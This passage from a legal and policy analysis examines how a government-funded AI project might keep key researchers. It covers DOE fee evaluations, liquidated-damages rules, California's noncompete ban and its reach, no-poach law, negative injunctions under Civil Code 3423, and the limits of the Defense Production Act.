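The department also regularly evaluates many of its contractors to decide how much fee they earn. *Clause I.131* of the contract for Fermilab, the particle physics laboratory in Illinois, sets out the process. The department writes an evaluation plan before each period begins. Afterwards, a fee-determining official decides alone how much of the available fee the contractor has earned. The criteria should be objective, but the department may include subjective ones.

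The Fermilab clause does not mention turnover, but officials could add retention to the plan. A public AI project might tie a tenth of the year's fee to how many named researchers are still working on it in December. Officials could usually add such a test partway through the year if they gave notice at least ninety days before the period ended and at least thirty days before the change took effect.

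The University of California runs Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory for the department and is already expected to retain its staff. The University of California's *Supplies or Services and Prices/Costs* requires the contractor to "attract, develop, and retain an outstanding work force" and allows it to earn a performance fee of up to $10.9 million a year from October 2025. An official who thought the laboratory had let too many good scientists leave could give it a lower score. Unlike a key-personnel clause, this expectation covers people the contract doesn't name, and it doesn't lapse after two or three years.

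A departure can also reduce the fee even when the fee doesn't depend on retention. If the lab earns part of its fee by finishing a training run by September, and losing a researcher delays the run until November, the lab may lose that part whether she resigned or the lab moved her to other work.

These evaluations can involve much more money than the key-personnel clauses. The Los Alamos contractor earned $33.1 million of an available $40.8 million in its first year, and $42.5 million of $45.5 million in its second. The $7.7 million it failed to earn in the first year was more than five times the forfeiture for one key person at the original pay limit. The figures don't show whether staffing contributed to the shortfall.

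An evaluation warns the contractor less clearly than a fixed sum does, because a weak score can have many causes and the firm may never learn what one resignation cost it. Retention tests are also easy to pass without helping the project. A lab might keep people on the project's books who no longer contribute much, or persuade a researcher who has decided to leave to wait until after the test.

### When a fixed sum looks like a penalty

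Officials like fixed sums because nobody has to prove what a departure cost. But US courts generally refuse to enforce a sum that punishes a contractor instead of compensating the other side. When the parties sign, the sum should be a reasonable forecast of a loss that would be hard to measure. In *Priebe & Sons v. United States* (1947), the Supreme Court refused to enforce a fixed charge against a seller of dried eggs who had missed a deadline for having the eggs inspected and ready. The missed deadline had not delayed their shipment.

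The petroleum contract's $600,000 cut is open to the same objection. The contractor could lose as much when a safety manager leaves after twenty-three months and a better successor is waiting as when a project manager leaves in the first week. The government could answer that the cut is an agreed condition on earning an incentive fee, so the rule on damages doesn't apply. It could add that the officer's power to waive part of the cut keeps the sum close to the real harm. It is uncertain whether a court would accept either answer.

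The parties to an international project might choose English law, which treats the question differently. English courts apply their rule on penalties only to sums that fall due because of a breach, and ask whether the sum is out of all proportion to the other side's legitimate interest. If an officer had approved the change, there might be no breach, and the rule might not apply.

The risk grows if a public AI project picks a sum large enough to worry a frontier lab, such as $100 million for one researcher. That charge would look like punishment unless officials could show how they calculated it. Before signing, they could estimate how long it would take to replace the researcher and what each week of delay would cost. If they expected ten weeks at $3 million a week in idle computing and salaries, they could justify a charge of $30 million. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's approach largely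 avoids the problem because it compensates the government for actual losses.

### The enforcement record

There is little public evidence of how the department uses these powers. A general web search found no case in which it imposed or waived one of the cuts. This is weak evidence that it has never done either, because such a search could easily miss the fee determinations, audits and contract appeal board decisions where a case would most likely appear. A waiver might be recorded only in a letter to the contractor, and a contractor that lost $600,000 might prefer not to dispute the cut with its customer in public.

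Without a record of past decisions, a bidder has to guess how lenient an officer will be. An officer who depends on the contractor's goodwill for another eight years has some reason to grant a waiver, especially if the key person resigned and the firm quickly found a good successor.

### What the clause is worth to the firm

Suppose an AI lab's contract copies the $600,000 clause, and a rival makes an offer to one of its key researchers eight months after she took the post. Assume that a resignation triggers the cut and that the officer has a 50% chance of waiving all of it. If she leaves, the lab's expected loss under the clause is $300,000. A lab that cares only about its average costs would therefore spend up to $300,000 more to keep her than it would without the clause, so a limit of $5 million would rise to $5.3 million.

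The clause will usually add less than $300,000 to the value of trying to keep her, because the attempt may fail. If a bonus lowers the chance of her leaving within the two years from 60% to 40%, the clause makes that bonus worth $60,000 more to the lab (20% of $300,000). If the lab thinks there is an even chance that a resignation counts under the clause, the figure falls to $30,000.

The incentive also ends abruptly at the second anniversary. A week before it, the lab still has $300,000 at stake and would gladly pay her to delay leaving by two weeks. The day after, the clause gives the lab no extra reason to keep her, even if the project's most important training run falls in the third year. A lab that wants to move her to a commercial product can wait until the anniversary has passed, although it would still need the officer's approval.

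The petroleum contract's pay rules could work against the clause. The government reimburses certain raises for key people only if the contracting officer approves them first, and the top manager's reimbursed base salary is normally the ceiling for everyone else. An officer could therefore refuse to fund the raise that would have kept a researcher, then cut the lab's fee when she left. The lab could still give her the raise, but it would have to pay the full amount from its own profits. An AI lab would quickly hit this ceiling if its best researchers earned more than their managers.

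Defenders of these clauses can reply that contractors worry much more about their reputation and future awards than about $600,000. The petroleum contract supports this argument. The Department of Energy considers the contractor's performance when deciding whether to extend the contract, and an extension carries up to $50.7 million in fee. If a departure lowered the chance of an extension by 0.6 percentage points, the firm would expect to lose about $300,000, as much as it would under the clause. A drop of five points would cost it about $2.5 million. Performance can also affect the record that agencies consult when the firm bids for other work, so a company that depends on government contracts has strong reasons to keep its key people.

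These losses matter less to a frontier AI lab, which has other sources of revenue and may know that the government has nobody better to hire. Losing a famous researcher would also hurt the lab's reputation whether or not the contract penalized it, so the clause explains little of the lab's effort to keep her. The clause could matter more when the lab itself wants to move her. But if she would earn the lab an extra $2 million on a commercial product, an expected loss of $300,000 won't stop it from asking to reassign her, and keeping her on the project will depend on the contracting officer's willingness to refuse.

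## Can a lab stop a researcher from joining a competitor?

In a noncompete, unlike in a key-personnel clause, the researcher herself promises not to work for a competitor for some time after leaving. She can still resign, but if a court enforces the noncompete, she can't join a competitor until that time is up. Whether a court will enforce it depends largely on where she works. OpenAI, Anthropic and much of Google's AI business are in California, which has had a law against these promises since 1872.

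### California's ban

California's main provision, *Business and Professions Code Section 16600* (2024), voids any contract that keeps someone from engaging in a lawful profession, trade or business, with a few exceptions. Some courts used to allow restraints that closed off only a small part of the market, until the Supreme Court of California ended this in *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen LLP* (2008).

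Raymond Edwards was a tax manager in the Los Angeles office of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen. As a condition of the job, he agreed not to do the same kind of work for clients he had recently served for eighteen months after leaving. He could still serve anyone else, or take a job with one of those clients. The trial judge upheld the agreement because it was so narrow, but the California Supreme Court held that it was void unless it fitted an exception in the statute. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Supreme Court Affirms Ban on Noncompetition and Nonsolicitation Agreements* (2008), the court relied on a long-standing state policy in favour of open competition and employee mobility. An AI lab therefore can't make a noncompete valid by limiting it to three named rivals or to six months.

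In January 2024, California wrote the Edwards ruling into the statute and added *Business and Professions Code section 16600.5*, which makes void noncompetes unenforceable "regardless of where and when the contract was signed". The new section also bars employers from entering into such contracts or trying to enforce them. Workers can sue for damages or an injunction, and recover their legal fees if they win. In the bill that created the section, *Contracts in restraint of trade* (2023), the California Legislature complained that employers in the state were still asking workers to sign noncompetes that were clearly void.

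Firing someone for refusing to sign a noncompete was already risky in California. Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2023), a law firm's guide to the state's employment rules, mentions a $1.26 million award to a salesperson who was fired for refusing.

The most useful exception covers the sale of a business. Someone who sells a company, or all of their shares in it, may promise the buyer not to compete in the area where the company did business. Otherwise the seller could soon win back the customers and reputation the buyer had paid for. According to the 2024 edition of *Cal-Peculiarities*, if the seller also goes to work for the buyer, a noncompete in the employment agreement is void unless its purpose is to protect the goodwill of the business sold.

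A contractor lab could use the exception if it bought a start-up from the three researchers who founded it. The exception would not cover hundreds of employees who hold stock in a large lab and are not selling the company. If a lab gave a researcher a few shares so that she could sell them back, a court might well treat the sale as a sham.

### Contracts that choose another state's law

A lab might try to avoid the ban by writing Delaware or Florida law into its employment contracts. If the researcher lives and works in California, this will almost certainly fail in a California court. Bloomberg Law's *Case* (2026) reports that a federal court in the state disregarded a Delaware-law clause in a former chief executive's contract with Envista, a dental company, and held his noncompete void. Section 925 of California's Labor Code greatly limits an employer's ability to take such a case to another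 state's courts, as Seyfarth's 2022 edition explains. But the section has an exception for employees whose own lawyers helped negotiate the choice of law or court. A sought-after researcher who hires a lawyer to bargain over her pay could therefore lose section 925's protection, although she would still have section 16600's.

The outcome is less predictable when someone works in another state and moves to California for the new job. In *DraftKings Inc. v. Hermalyn* (2024), a federal appeals court upheld an order enforcing a one-year noncompete against Michael Hermalyn, an executive who had moved to Los Angeles to join a rival's subsidiary. He had worked for DraftKings, a Massachusetts betting company, mostly from New Jersey and New York. His contract specified Massachusetts law, and the court would have set that choice aside only if California's interest in the dispute was materially greater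 than Massachusetts's. The court found that it was not, partly because Massachusetts legislators had considered a ban like California's and chosen a compromise instead. The order covered the whole United States, including California.

According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Don't Bet Against Restrictive Covenants*, a California state judge had meanwhile concluded that Hermalyn would probably win under California law, but declined to intervene because of the Massachusetts case. The choice of court may therefore decide the outcome. Foley's *51 Imperfect Solutions to Noncompete Law* describes these disputes as often a race to file first. A researcher planning such a move and her new employer would both be wise to see a lawyer before she resigns.

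More recent decisions have favored workers. Lisa Carrandi signed a noncompete in Georgia, moved to California with the same employer, and then joined a competitor. When her former employer sued, she brought her own claim under section 16600.5. Foley's *Did the Eleventh Circuit Just Open the Door to Potential Extraterritorial Application* explains that an appeals court held in August 2025 that the contract's choice of Georgia law did not block her claim, because that choice covered only rights under the contract. The court did not decide which state's law would govern the claim.

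In June 2026, a North Carolina court found an employer liable under the California statute. Seyfarth's *Liability Knows No Borders* (2026) describes how BioSkryb, a biotechnology company, sued a co-founder, Jason West, partly to enforce promises not to recruit its staff or customers. BioSkryb later dropped its claims, but it had already broken the statute by bringing them. Its contract specified California law, and the court found enough of a connection to the state to uphold that choice. West had travelled there for the company at least twenty-five times. Similar travel had helped the former employer's case against Hermalyn, who had made at least twenty-five work trips to Massachusetts.

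A lab that uses one California-law contract for all its offices may therefore have given up noncompetes in states that would allow them. The statute's reach is probably limited. Fisher Phillips' *One Year of California's New Non-Compete Law* summarises a case in which a federal court refused to apply the statute to a Nevada worker and his Maryland employer. Employers can also argue that the Constitution prevents California from regulating contracts in other states, a question that remains open.

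### Federal contracts, federal law and federal land

The government could require the lab to impose noncompetes as a condition of the contract. That requirement alone probably wouldn't make them enforceable, because a contract term does not have the force of a federal statute. Since 2024, section 16600 has also expressly covered contracts that the restrained person did not sign, such as one between the government and a lab.

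*Taylor v. Lockheed Martin Corp.* (2000) is one of the few cases about whether a term in a federal contract can change which law applies to a contractor's workers. Walter Taylor, a rocket engine mechanic at Vandenberg, an Air Force base in California, argued that Lockheed's contract with the Air Force required the court to apply state law to his claims. The court found that the term he relied on covered only workplace safety and did not choose a law for employment disputes, so it did not need to decide what effect a clearer term would have. A term that explicitly required noncompetes would therefore be untested, and a lab that relied on one would risk paying damages to its own researchers.

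Congress could override California's ban on noncompetes by authorising them for a national AI project, because valid federal law displaces conflicting state law. No such statute exists. Without one, the lab could argue that the ban interferes with a uniquely federal interest. The US Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) to protect a maker of military helicopters from a lawsuit over a design that the government had approved. But the lab would have to show a significant conflict between the ban and federal policy, which would be difficult because the GAO considers it normal for a new contractor to recruit the old one's staff.

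Another possibility is to put the lab on federal land. A site becomes a federal enclave when a state hands full authority over it to the federal government, and most state laws passed after the handover don't apply there. Contractors have used this rule to defeat many employment claims. In *Geib v. Jacobs Technology Inc.*, a maintenance technician at NASA's research centre on Moffett Field, in Silicon Valley, lost his California wage claims in 2024 because the site had become an enclave in 1931. In *Kennicott v. Sandia Corporation*, a federal court also dismissed state-law claims against the company that then ran Sandia National Laboratories.

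Being on a federal enclave would do little to help a lab enforce noncompetes, because state laws that predate the handover of the land normally survive if they don't conflict with federal law. California's ban was almost sixty years old when Moffett Field was handed over in 1931, and no general federal statute on noncompetes conflicts with it. Section 16600.5, the 2024 law, gave workers a new right to sue, and the Geib court held that this kind of change is substantive and does not carry over to an enclave. On that reasoning, a lab at Moffett Field could ask researchers to sign noncompetes with little risk of a claim under section 16600.5, but the noncompetes would still be void.

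No court appears to have ruled on a noncompete in this setting. A lab could argue that California's noncompete ban was looser in 1931 than after Edwards, though the Edwards court described the ban as consistent since its enactment. The researcher could add that California has an interest in letting her take the new job because it is in San Francisco, outside the enclave. Federal ownership doesn't always make a site an enclave, so officials would need to check each site's history before relying on the rule.

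### Noncompetes outside California

The United States has no nationwide ban on noncompetes like California's. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, issued a rule in April 2024 that would have banned most of them. Foley's *Noncompete Agreements in 2026* (2026) reports that a federal court in Texas blocked the rule that August and the agency dropped its appeal in September 2025. A similar bill in Congress has stalled. The FTC now brings individual cases instead, including one against Rollins, a pest-control company whose noncompetes covered more than 18,000 employees. Herrick's *Significant 2026 Developments in Employee Mobility and Restrictive Covenant Law* (2026) reports that Rollins agreed in June to stop enforcing them. The FTC is unlikely to go after a carefully drafted noncompete for twelve highly paid researchers next.

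The law therefore still depends on the state or country. This is how the main alternatives would treat a senior AI researcher in late 2026:

| Place | Is a noncompete enforceable? | Longest term | Pay during the term |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | No, apart from sales of a business and similar exceptions | None | Not applicable |
| Washington | Yes, until June 30, 2027 | 18 months | Generally none required |
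| Massachusetts | Yes, with conditions | One year, or two after some kinds of misconduct | Part of salary, or another agreed benefit |
| Florida | Yes, with a strong presumption in the employer's favour | Four years | None for a noncompete; base salary and benefits for garden leave |
| Britain | Only if reasonable | No fixed limit | None required for a noncompete; normal pay for garden leave |
| China | Yes, for senior staff and people who know secrets | Two years | Monthly compensation |

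Washington matters because Microsoft and Amazon have their headquarters there. Barnes & Thornburg's *Washington's New Noncompete Law* (2026) explains that the state used to allow noncompetes for workers above a salary threshold, and that legislators decided this limit was too weak. The new ban also covers independent contractors and voids agreements signed before it takes effect. A noncompete that a Seattle researcher signs today could therefore become void next summer.

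Florida has gone furthest in the other direction, toward enforcing noncompetes. According to Faegre Drinker's *Top 10 Noncompete Developments of 2025* (2026), the state's CHOICE Act, in force since July 2025, covers people who earn more than twice the average wage in their county. Employers must give them seven days to consider the agreement, and they must acknowledge in writing that the job will give them access to confidential information or customers. If the employer meets these and a few other conditions, a court must order the worker to comply unless there is clear and convincing evidence that the agreement is unenforceable.

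The Florida law also allows up to four years of garden leave, a paid notice period in which the employee does no work but may not start another job without permission. The employer has to pay only base salary and benefits. For a researcher who earns $500,000 in salary and $4 million a year in stock, four years of garden leave would cost the lab $2 million plus benefits. She would lose $16 million in stock if she stopped receiving it when she stopped working. The lab may also shorten the leave on thirty days' notice, so it could stop paying once her knowledge was out of date.

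States that host national laboratories fall in between. According to Foley, New Mexico, home of Los Alamos and Sandia, bans noncompetes only for health workers and otherwise enforces them if they are reasonable. Idaho allows them for up to eighteen months, but only for "key" personnel, a group that should include most of the researchers a government would name in a contract. New York's Senate passed a bill to limit noncompetes in 2026, but it stalled in the Assembly. The bill would not have covered people earning at least $500,000 a year, a group that includes many frontier researchers.

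In Britain, a court enforces a noncompete only if it protects a legitimate interest, such as trade secrets, and goes no further than reasonably necessary. A previous government proposed capping noncompetes at three months in 2023 but never enacted the cap. In November 2025, the current government published a working paper with options ranging from a cap to a complete ban, with comments open until February 2026. The reasonableness test applies until Parliament changes the law.

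Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind, which is based in London, had used the British rules to keep some researchers away from competitors for six months, and some senior ones for a year, while continuing to pay them. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind research leader who had moved to Microsoft, wrote publicly that people at DeepMind contacted him every week to ask how to escape their notice periods and noncompetes. Google replied that it used noncompetes selectively. The episode suggests that these terms do delay researchers, but also make some of them miserable.

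China's Labour Contract Law allows noncompetes for senior managers, senior technical staff and others with a duty of confidentiality. The employer must pay monthly compensation, and if the contract sets no figure, courts normally use 30% of the person's average pay over their last year. A researcher who breaks the agreement may owe a sum set in the contract and still have to comply for the rest of the term. But she can ask a court to release her if the employer fails to pay the compensation for three months. A public AI project owned by democratic countries would be very unlikely to locate in China, but the comparison is useful because China has a highly competitive AI industry even though noncompetes are legal there. A ban like California's therefore does not seem to be necessary for such an industry to develop.

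### How much noncompetes reduce mobility

The best-known study of noncompetes and inventors is *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (2009), by Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming. Michigan had long refused to enforce noncompetes, but in 1985 it repealed the ban, apparently by accident, as part of a wider reform of competition law. Marx, Strumsky and Fleming used patent records to track inventors' moves between employers. They compared Michigan inventors with inventors in states that still did not enforce noncompetes, before and after the repeal. Mobility in Michigan fell by about 8% relative to those states. The drop was larger among inventors with skills specific to their firm or a narrow technical speciality, a description that seems to fit frontier AI researchers.

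Hawaii banned noncompetes for technology workers in 2015. *Locked In?*, a 2022 paper by Natarajan Balasubramanian and four colleagues in the Journal of Human Resources, found that mobility then rose by about 11% and the wages of newly hired workers rose by about 4%.

These are changes in a rate, so they are smaller than they may sound. If ten of a lab's hundred researchers would normally leave in a year, an 8% reduction means about nine leave instead. The figures also average over many people who never signed a noncompete or whose employer would not have sued. The effect must be larger for someone who has signed one and whose employer is ready to sue, though neither study measures how much larger.

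Both studies have other limits. A move shows up in patent data only if the inventor files patents both before and after it. Michigan's economy in the 1980s depended heavily on the car industry, which the researchers had to adjust for, and Hawaii's technology sector is small and far from its competitors. Jonathan Barnett and Ted Sichelman, two law professors who defend noncompetes, argue that the evidence against noncompetes is much weaker than reformers suppose. Perhaps most important, neither study covers people whose new employer might offer them tens of millions of dollars. A rival willing to spend that much on a researcher can pay her to wait out a year, or cover the cost of fighting the noncompete in court.

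Noncompetes also seem to affect people who could safely ignore them. Evan Starr, J.J. Prescott and Norman Bishara surveyed American workers and found that those with noncompetes changed jobs less even in states that did not enforce them. Many seemed to believe their noncompetes were enforceable. An unenforceable noncompete is unlikely to keep a researcher the lab badly wants to retain, because the rival's lawyers will tell her it can't be enforced before she accepts their offer.

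### Choosing a site for its noncompete law

A public AI project that could choose its location might benefit from a state such as Florida. It could recruit freely from California, where researchers have no enforceable noncompetes, while researchers who left the project would have to wait a long time before joining a competitor. Over several years, this would shift the movement of researchers in the project's favour. The delay would also make departing researchers less useful to a rival, since much of what they know about the current generation of models will be outdated in two years. The project would have other ways to protect its secrets.

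The main difficulty is getting the researchers to move. The twelve people on the hypothetical lab's list live in California, and nothing obliges them to leave. To bring them under Florida law, the lab would have to ask them to relocate and sign agreements that could keep them from working for a competitor for up to four years, while they were still free to join one. Those with the best outside offers would be the most likely to refuse. The project could lose several researchers before work began, and it would have to pay the others a great deal to sign.

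The site could also put off people the project hopes to hire later. In a second study of Michigan, published in 2015, Marx, Jasjit Singh and Fleming found that the state lost inventors, especially those with the most influential patents, to places that did not enforce noncompetes. A similar effect would hurt the project because it is hiring from a small pool of people who can all choose where to live.

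If a researcher left the Florida site for a San Francisco lab, courts in both states might claim jurisdiction. DraftKings suggests that a court outside California could enforce the agreement, at least if she had worked outside California. But that decision relied on a compromise in Massachusetts law, which limits such bans to one year for most people. A judge might be less willing to enforce a four-year ban, and nobody yet knows how a conflict between Florida and California law would end.

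Noncompetes could even work against the project. Suppose the contractor lab performs badly and the government gives the work to another company. In an ordinary handover, many of the old contractor's staff would move to the new one, as the call-centre workers in the AFCO case were ready to do. Enforceable noncompetes would let the old lab block them, leaving the government to choose between a bad contractor and a new one without the team. A project that allowed noncompetes should at least require an exception for anyone moving to a successor contractor or to the government.

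A noncompete can at most make leaving expensive. A researcher who stays only to avoid a year out of work may do the minimum, and a court can't easily tell a lack of effort from a run of bad ideas. If she leaves anyway, she contributes nothing while she waits out the restriction. If the contract reimburses costs, the project would also have to decide whether taxpayers should fund her garden leave, during which she would be paid but do no AI research. She might spend that time planning a company to start the day the restriction ends.

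### Why labs can't agree not to hire from each other

Agreements between labs not to recruit each other's researchers, called no-poach agreements, are usually illegal. They would otherwise be an alternative to noncompetes that researchers can't or won't sign. Three or four companies employ most of the people who can build frontier models, so an agreement among them would cover much of the market.

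Silicon Valley companies have tried to keep employees from joining competitors. In 2010, the US Department of Justice accused Adobe, Apple, Google, Intel, Intuit and Pixar of agreeing in pairs not to cold-call each other's employees, and it later brought a similar case against Lucasfilm. The companies settled and promised to stop. About 64,000 technical workers then sued for the pay they said they had lost. Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe settled for $415 million in 2015, after a judge had rejected a lower offer, and the other three paid $20 million. That comes to roughly $6,800 per worker before legal fees. The government treated the agreements as a restraint on competition even though they only stopped recruiters from calling and did not forbid anyone to apply for a job elsewhere.

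American authorities have since become stricter. Officials announced in 2016 that they would treat plain no-poach agreements as crimes, although prosecutors have had trouble persuading juries to convict. The FTC also continues to bring civil cases. Herrick reports that an FTC order finalised in February 2026 required Adamas, a building-services contractor, to stop enforcing no-hire agreements.

The European Commission reached its first decision against a no-poach agreement in June 2025. It fined two food-delivery companies, Delivery Hero and Glovo, €329 million for a cartel that also involved sharing sensitive information and dividing up national markets. When Delivery Hero bought a minority stake in Glovo, the shareholders' agreement included a limited hiring restriction, which grew into a general understanding that neither company would approach the other's staff. The case is relevant to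 AI labs because several of them have large technology companies as both investors and competitors. In the same month, the French competition authority fined engineering and IT firms €29.5 million over no-poach agreements.

California law can also block agreements that bar one company from soliciting or hiring another's employees. Seyfarth's 2023 guide cites a 2012 federal decision that used section 16600 to void one company's promise not to solicit another's employees. The guide also describes a state court's refusal to enforce a consulting firm's no-hire clause against a customer. The clause covered all of the firm's employees, including those who had never worked for the customer, and the court gave more weight to the employees' freedom to change jobs.

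A narrower restriction might survive under federal competition law. Suppose two labs lend researchers to a joint team within the public project, and each agrees not to recruit the other's researchers from that team until the work ends. Federal courts judge a restriction more leniently if a legitimate joint venture reasonably needs it, because companies might otherwise refuse to contribute their best people. The restriction could be no broader than that purpose requires, so it could not cover the thousands of employees outside the joint team. The labs would also have to consider California law.

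Congress could also exempt the labs from competition law. The Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for directing industry towards national defence, gives companies a defence against competition claims when they act under certain voluntary agreements approved by the government. It is doubtful that this could cover a pact about hiring, and such a pact would be unlikely to win over researchers whose cooperation the project needs. Even a lawful pact would leave them free to join a company outside it, start their own, or return to a university.

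## Can a court or a government make a researcher stay?

The managers of a public project want a researcher to keep working on it, but a noncompete can only keep her away from competitors. Courts in the United States and Britain won't order an employee to keep working, even if she has signed up for a fixed number of years. At most, an employer can usually get an order that stops her from working for someone else until the contract ends.

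### Why courts refuse to order people to work

Judges have long refused to order people to do work they promised to do, although they can order someone who agreed to sell a house to hand it over. To enforce an order to work, they would have to supervise the job and decide whether a resentful employee was really trying. They also usually regard money as an adequate substitute.

In an English dispute over an opera singer, a court found a partial way to hold a performer to her contract. Johanna Wagner had agreed to sing for three months at Benjamin Lumley's theatre in London, and nowhere else during that time without his permission. A rival theatre then offered her more money. In *Lumley v Wagner* (1852), the judge accepted that he could not make her sing for Lumley, but he ordered her not to sing for the rival, using what lawyers call a negative injunction. The order kept Wagner from the rival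 theatre, but she did not sing for Lumley that season either.

In the United States, courts' refusal to order someone to keep working has a constitutional basis in the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery and involuntary servitude in 1865. *Beverly Glen Music, Inc. v. Warner Communications, Inc.* (1986), a California Court of Appeal decision, held that neither an order to perform nor an injunction may compel an unwilling employee to continue. The court thought the only purpose of a negative injunction was to pressure the employee to return by cutting off her income, and wrote that the employer gains nothing if she holds out. That is truer of a record label than of an AI lab, which might gain a good deal from preventing a researcher from working for a rival for a year.

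The amendment also limits what legislators can do. Alonzo Bailey, a Black farm worker in Alabama, took a $15 advance on a year's contract at $12 a month and left after just over a month. State law treated leaving without repaying the advance as evidence that he had meant to defraud his employer, and a rule of evidence kept him from testifying about his intentions. A court fined him, with 136 days of hard labour if he didn't pay. The US Supreme Court struck the law down in *Bailey v. Alabama* (1911). A state may let an employer sue for losses from a breach, but it may not use criminal punishment to make someone work off a contract or a debt. Congress therefore couldn't simply make it a crime for a key person to resign from a public AI project.

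Britain has much the same rule in statute. The Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992 forbids courts from compelling an employee to work or to attend a workplace, which would protect the lab's London staff.

### California's exception for unusual talent

California originally rejected negative injunctions for employees, then made an exception in 1919. The current version, California's *Civil Code section 3423*, covers written contracts for services of a "special, unique, unusual, extraordinary, or intellectual character". The services must have a peculiar value that damages could not adequately replace. The employer must also meet a pay test, which for contracts signed since 1994 works like this:

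| Year of the contract | Pay the contract must guarantee | Extra the employer must actually have paid |
|---|---|---|
| First | $9,000 | None |
| Second | $12,000 | None |
| Third | $15,000 | None |
| Fourth and fifth | $15,000 a year | $15,000 a year |
| Sixth and seventh | $15,000 a year | $30,000 a year |

Pay above the minimum in one year counts towards later years. A contract that guarantees too little can still qualify if the employee has received at least ten times the total minimum, which comes to $360,000 by the end of the third year. The employer can make up a shortfall just before it asks for the injunction.

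These sums make more sense for unknown singers than for AI researchers. Motown signed the singer Teena Marie (Mary Christine Brockert) in 1976. Her contract gave the company the option, but not the obligation, to pay her $6,000 a year, then the statutory minimum. After she left, a trial judge ordered her not to record for anyone else. The California Court of Appeal reversed that order in *Motown v. Brockert* (1984), because an employer that wants such an order must commit to the pay from the start. In effect, the pay test separated performers whom a company already valued from those it was holding on to in case they became famous, but it doesn't make that distinction for a researcher on $500,000 a year.

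The same test applied to Beverly Glen, a small record company, when the singer Anita Baker left it for Warner. Her contract did not guarantee the minimum pay, so the company could not stop her from recording elsewhere. It then asked the court to forbid Warner to employ her. The judges refused because the effect on Baker would have been the same, but said the company could seek damages from Warner instead.

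Even if a personal service contract is otherwise enforceable, California's *Labor Code section 2855* prevents an employer from enforcing it against an employee more than seven years after she starts work under it. The best-known case on the limit is the California Court of Appeal's *De Haviland v. Warner Bros. Pictures* (1944). Olivia de Havilland had started work for the studio in May 1936. Whenever she refused a role, the studio suspended her without pay and added the lost time to her contract, about twenty-five weeks in all. The court held that seven years meant seven calendar years, so the studio could not enforce the contract after May 1943. She could not waive the limit either, because otherwise anyone who signed a longer contract would waive it by signing.

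Seven years is a very long time in AI, so the cap would rarely affect a public project. It might matter for a researcher who signs successive contracts with the same lab. Employers argue that each genuinely new agreement starts a new seven-year period, but the law is unsettled.

### Fox v. Netflix

The film company Fox employed many of its executives on fixed terms, which some of its managers admitted using to "lock in" staff. Netflix hired two of these executives, Marcos Waltenberg and Tara Flynn, before their terms ended. It at least doubled their salaries and agreed to cover any claim Fox brought against them. Fox sued Netflix, and the Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Ruling on Submitted Motion* (2019) bars Netflix from soliciting Fox employees who have valid fixed-term agreements or inducing them to break those agreements.

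Netflix appealed and lost in *Twentieth Century Fox Film Corp. v. Netflix* (2021). The California Court of Appeal found nothing wrong with fixed terms as such, because they help both sides plan. It upheld the order partly because the order bound only Netflix. Fox's employees could still leave at any time, though they might face a claim for breach of contract. Netflix could hire them mid-term if they approached it first and it did nothing to induce them to leave. The court distinguished Beverly Glen because Fox had never asked it to stop Netflix from employing Waltenberg or Flynn. The opinion is unpublished, so other litigants generally can't cite it as precedent.

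Fox won the case but kept neither executive, and its fixed-term contracts don't seem to have deterred many others from leaving. In the two years after Fox sued, Netflix made offers to fourteen Fox employees who were still under contract and hired eight of them. Damages were not much of a threat either. Fox offered to accept one dollar for each of the two original departures, but the trial judge thought it disputable whether Fox had lost anything, since it had promoted a lower-paid employee into Waltenberg's job.

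### A three-year contract for one researcher

Suppose the lab persuades its head of pretraining to sign a three-year contract at a guaranteed $500,000 a year. Unlike an at-will researcher, she has promised to stay. After fourteen months, she accepts an offer from a rival.

Her contract is in writing and easily passes the pay test, so the dispute would be about her work. Directing a large training run is plainly intellectual, but the lab would have to show that her contribution had a value that money couldn't replace. The project's key-personnel clause would help its case, because it lists her as essential. It would weaken that case if the contracting officer had already approved her deputy as an equally good substitute.

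The lab could not settle whether her services are unique by saying so in her contract. Fox had copied the statute's wording almost exactly into the contract of Waltenberg, its vice president of promotions, and Netflix argued that the clause deliberately misdescribed the work.

If the lab persuaded the judge, the judge could forbid her to work for others for the remaining twenty-two months. The judge could also refuse, because an injunction is a discretionary remedy and this one would keep her out of her profession. Either way, she would not have to go back to the lab.

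It is unclear how such an order fits with section 16600, California's ban on noncompetes. The usual explanation is that a noncompete restrains people after their agreed term of employment ends, whereas a negative injunction lasts only until the end of that term. The California Court of Appeal reasoned this way about Fox's options to extend its contracts. But the two restraints have nearly the same effect on a researcher who has already left, and the Fox decision came before the legislature instructed courts in 2024 to read the ban broadly. Her lawyers would argue that the ban now protects her too. The lab could reply that legislators left section 3423 in place. A lab that relied on this remedy would be taking a real risk, since the leading cases concern performers.

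The lab would have a better claim against the rival. A company that knowingly induces someone to break a fixed-term contract may be liable for interfering with it, while a competitor is normally free to recruit at-will staff. The lab could ask for damages and for an order like the one against Netflix, but neither would help much if the researcher had contacted the rival herself.

Fixed terms also have drawbacks for the employer. The lab would first have to persuade twelve people with excellent alternatives to sign. Under California law, it could then dismiss them early only for a wilful breach of duty, habitual neglect or incapacity, so it might have to pay a disappointing researcher for three years.

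A public project that encouraged fixed terms would need to watch for the lab trading key researchers to competitors. Fox sometimes released employees to a competitor in exchange for something of value. An AI lab could likewise release its head of pretraining to a rival in return for computing capacity or a dropped lawsuit. The project could prevent such trades by requiring the contracting officer's approval before the lab released a key person from her term.

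### Whether the Defense Production Act covers people

A government has powers that an employer lacks, and in the United States the obvious one to try is the Defense Production Act. The U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders* lets the president require companies to accept national defence contracts and perform them ahead of other work, but it expressly excludes "contracts of employment". The exclusion dates from the U.S. Congress' *Defense Production Act of 1950* (1950). The president could perhaps order a lab to take on the public project's work, but could not use this power to order a researcher to take or keep a job.

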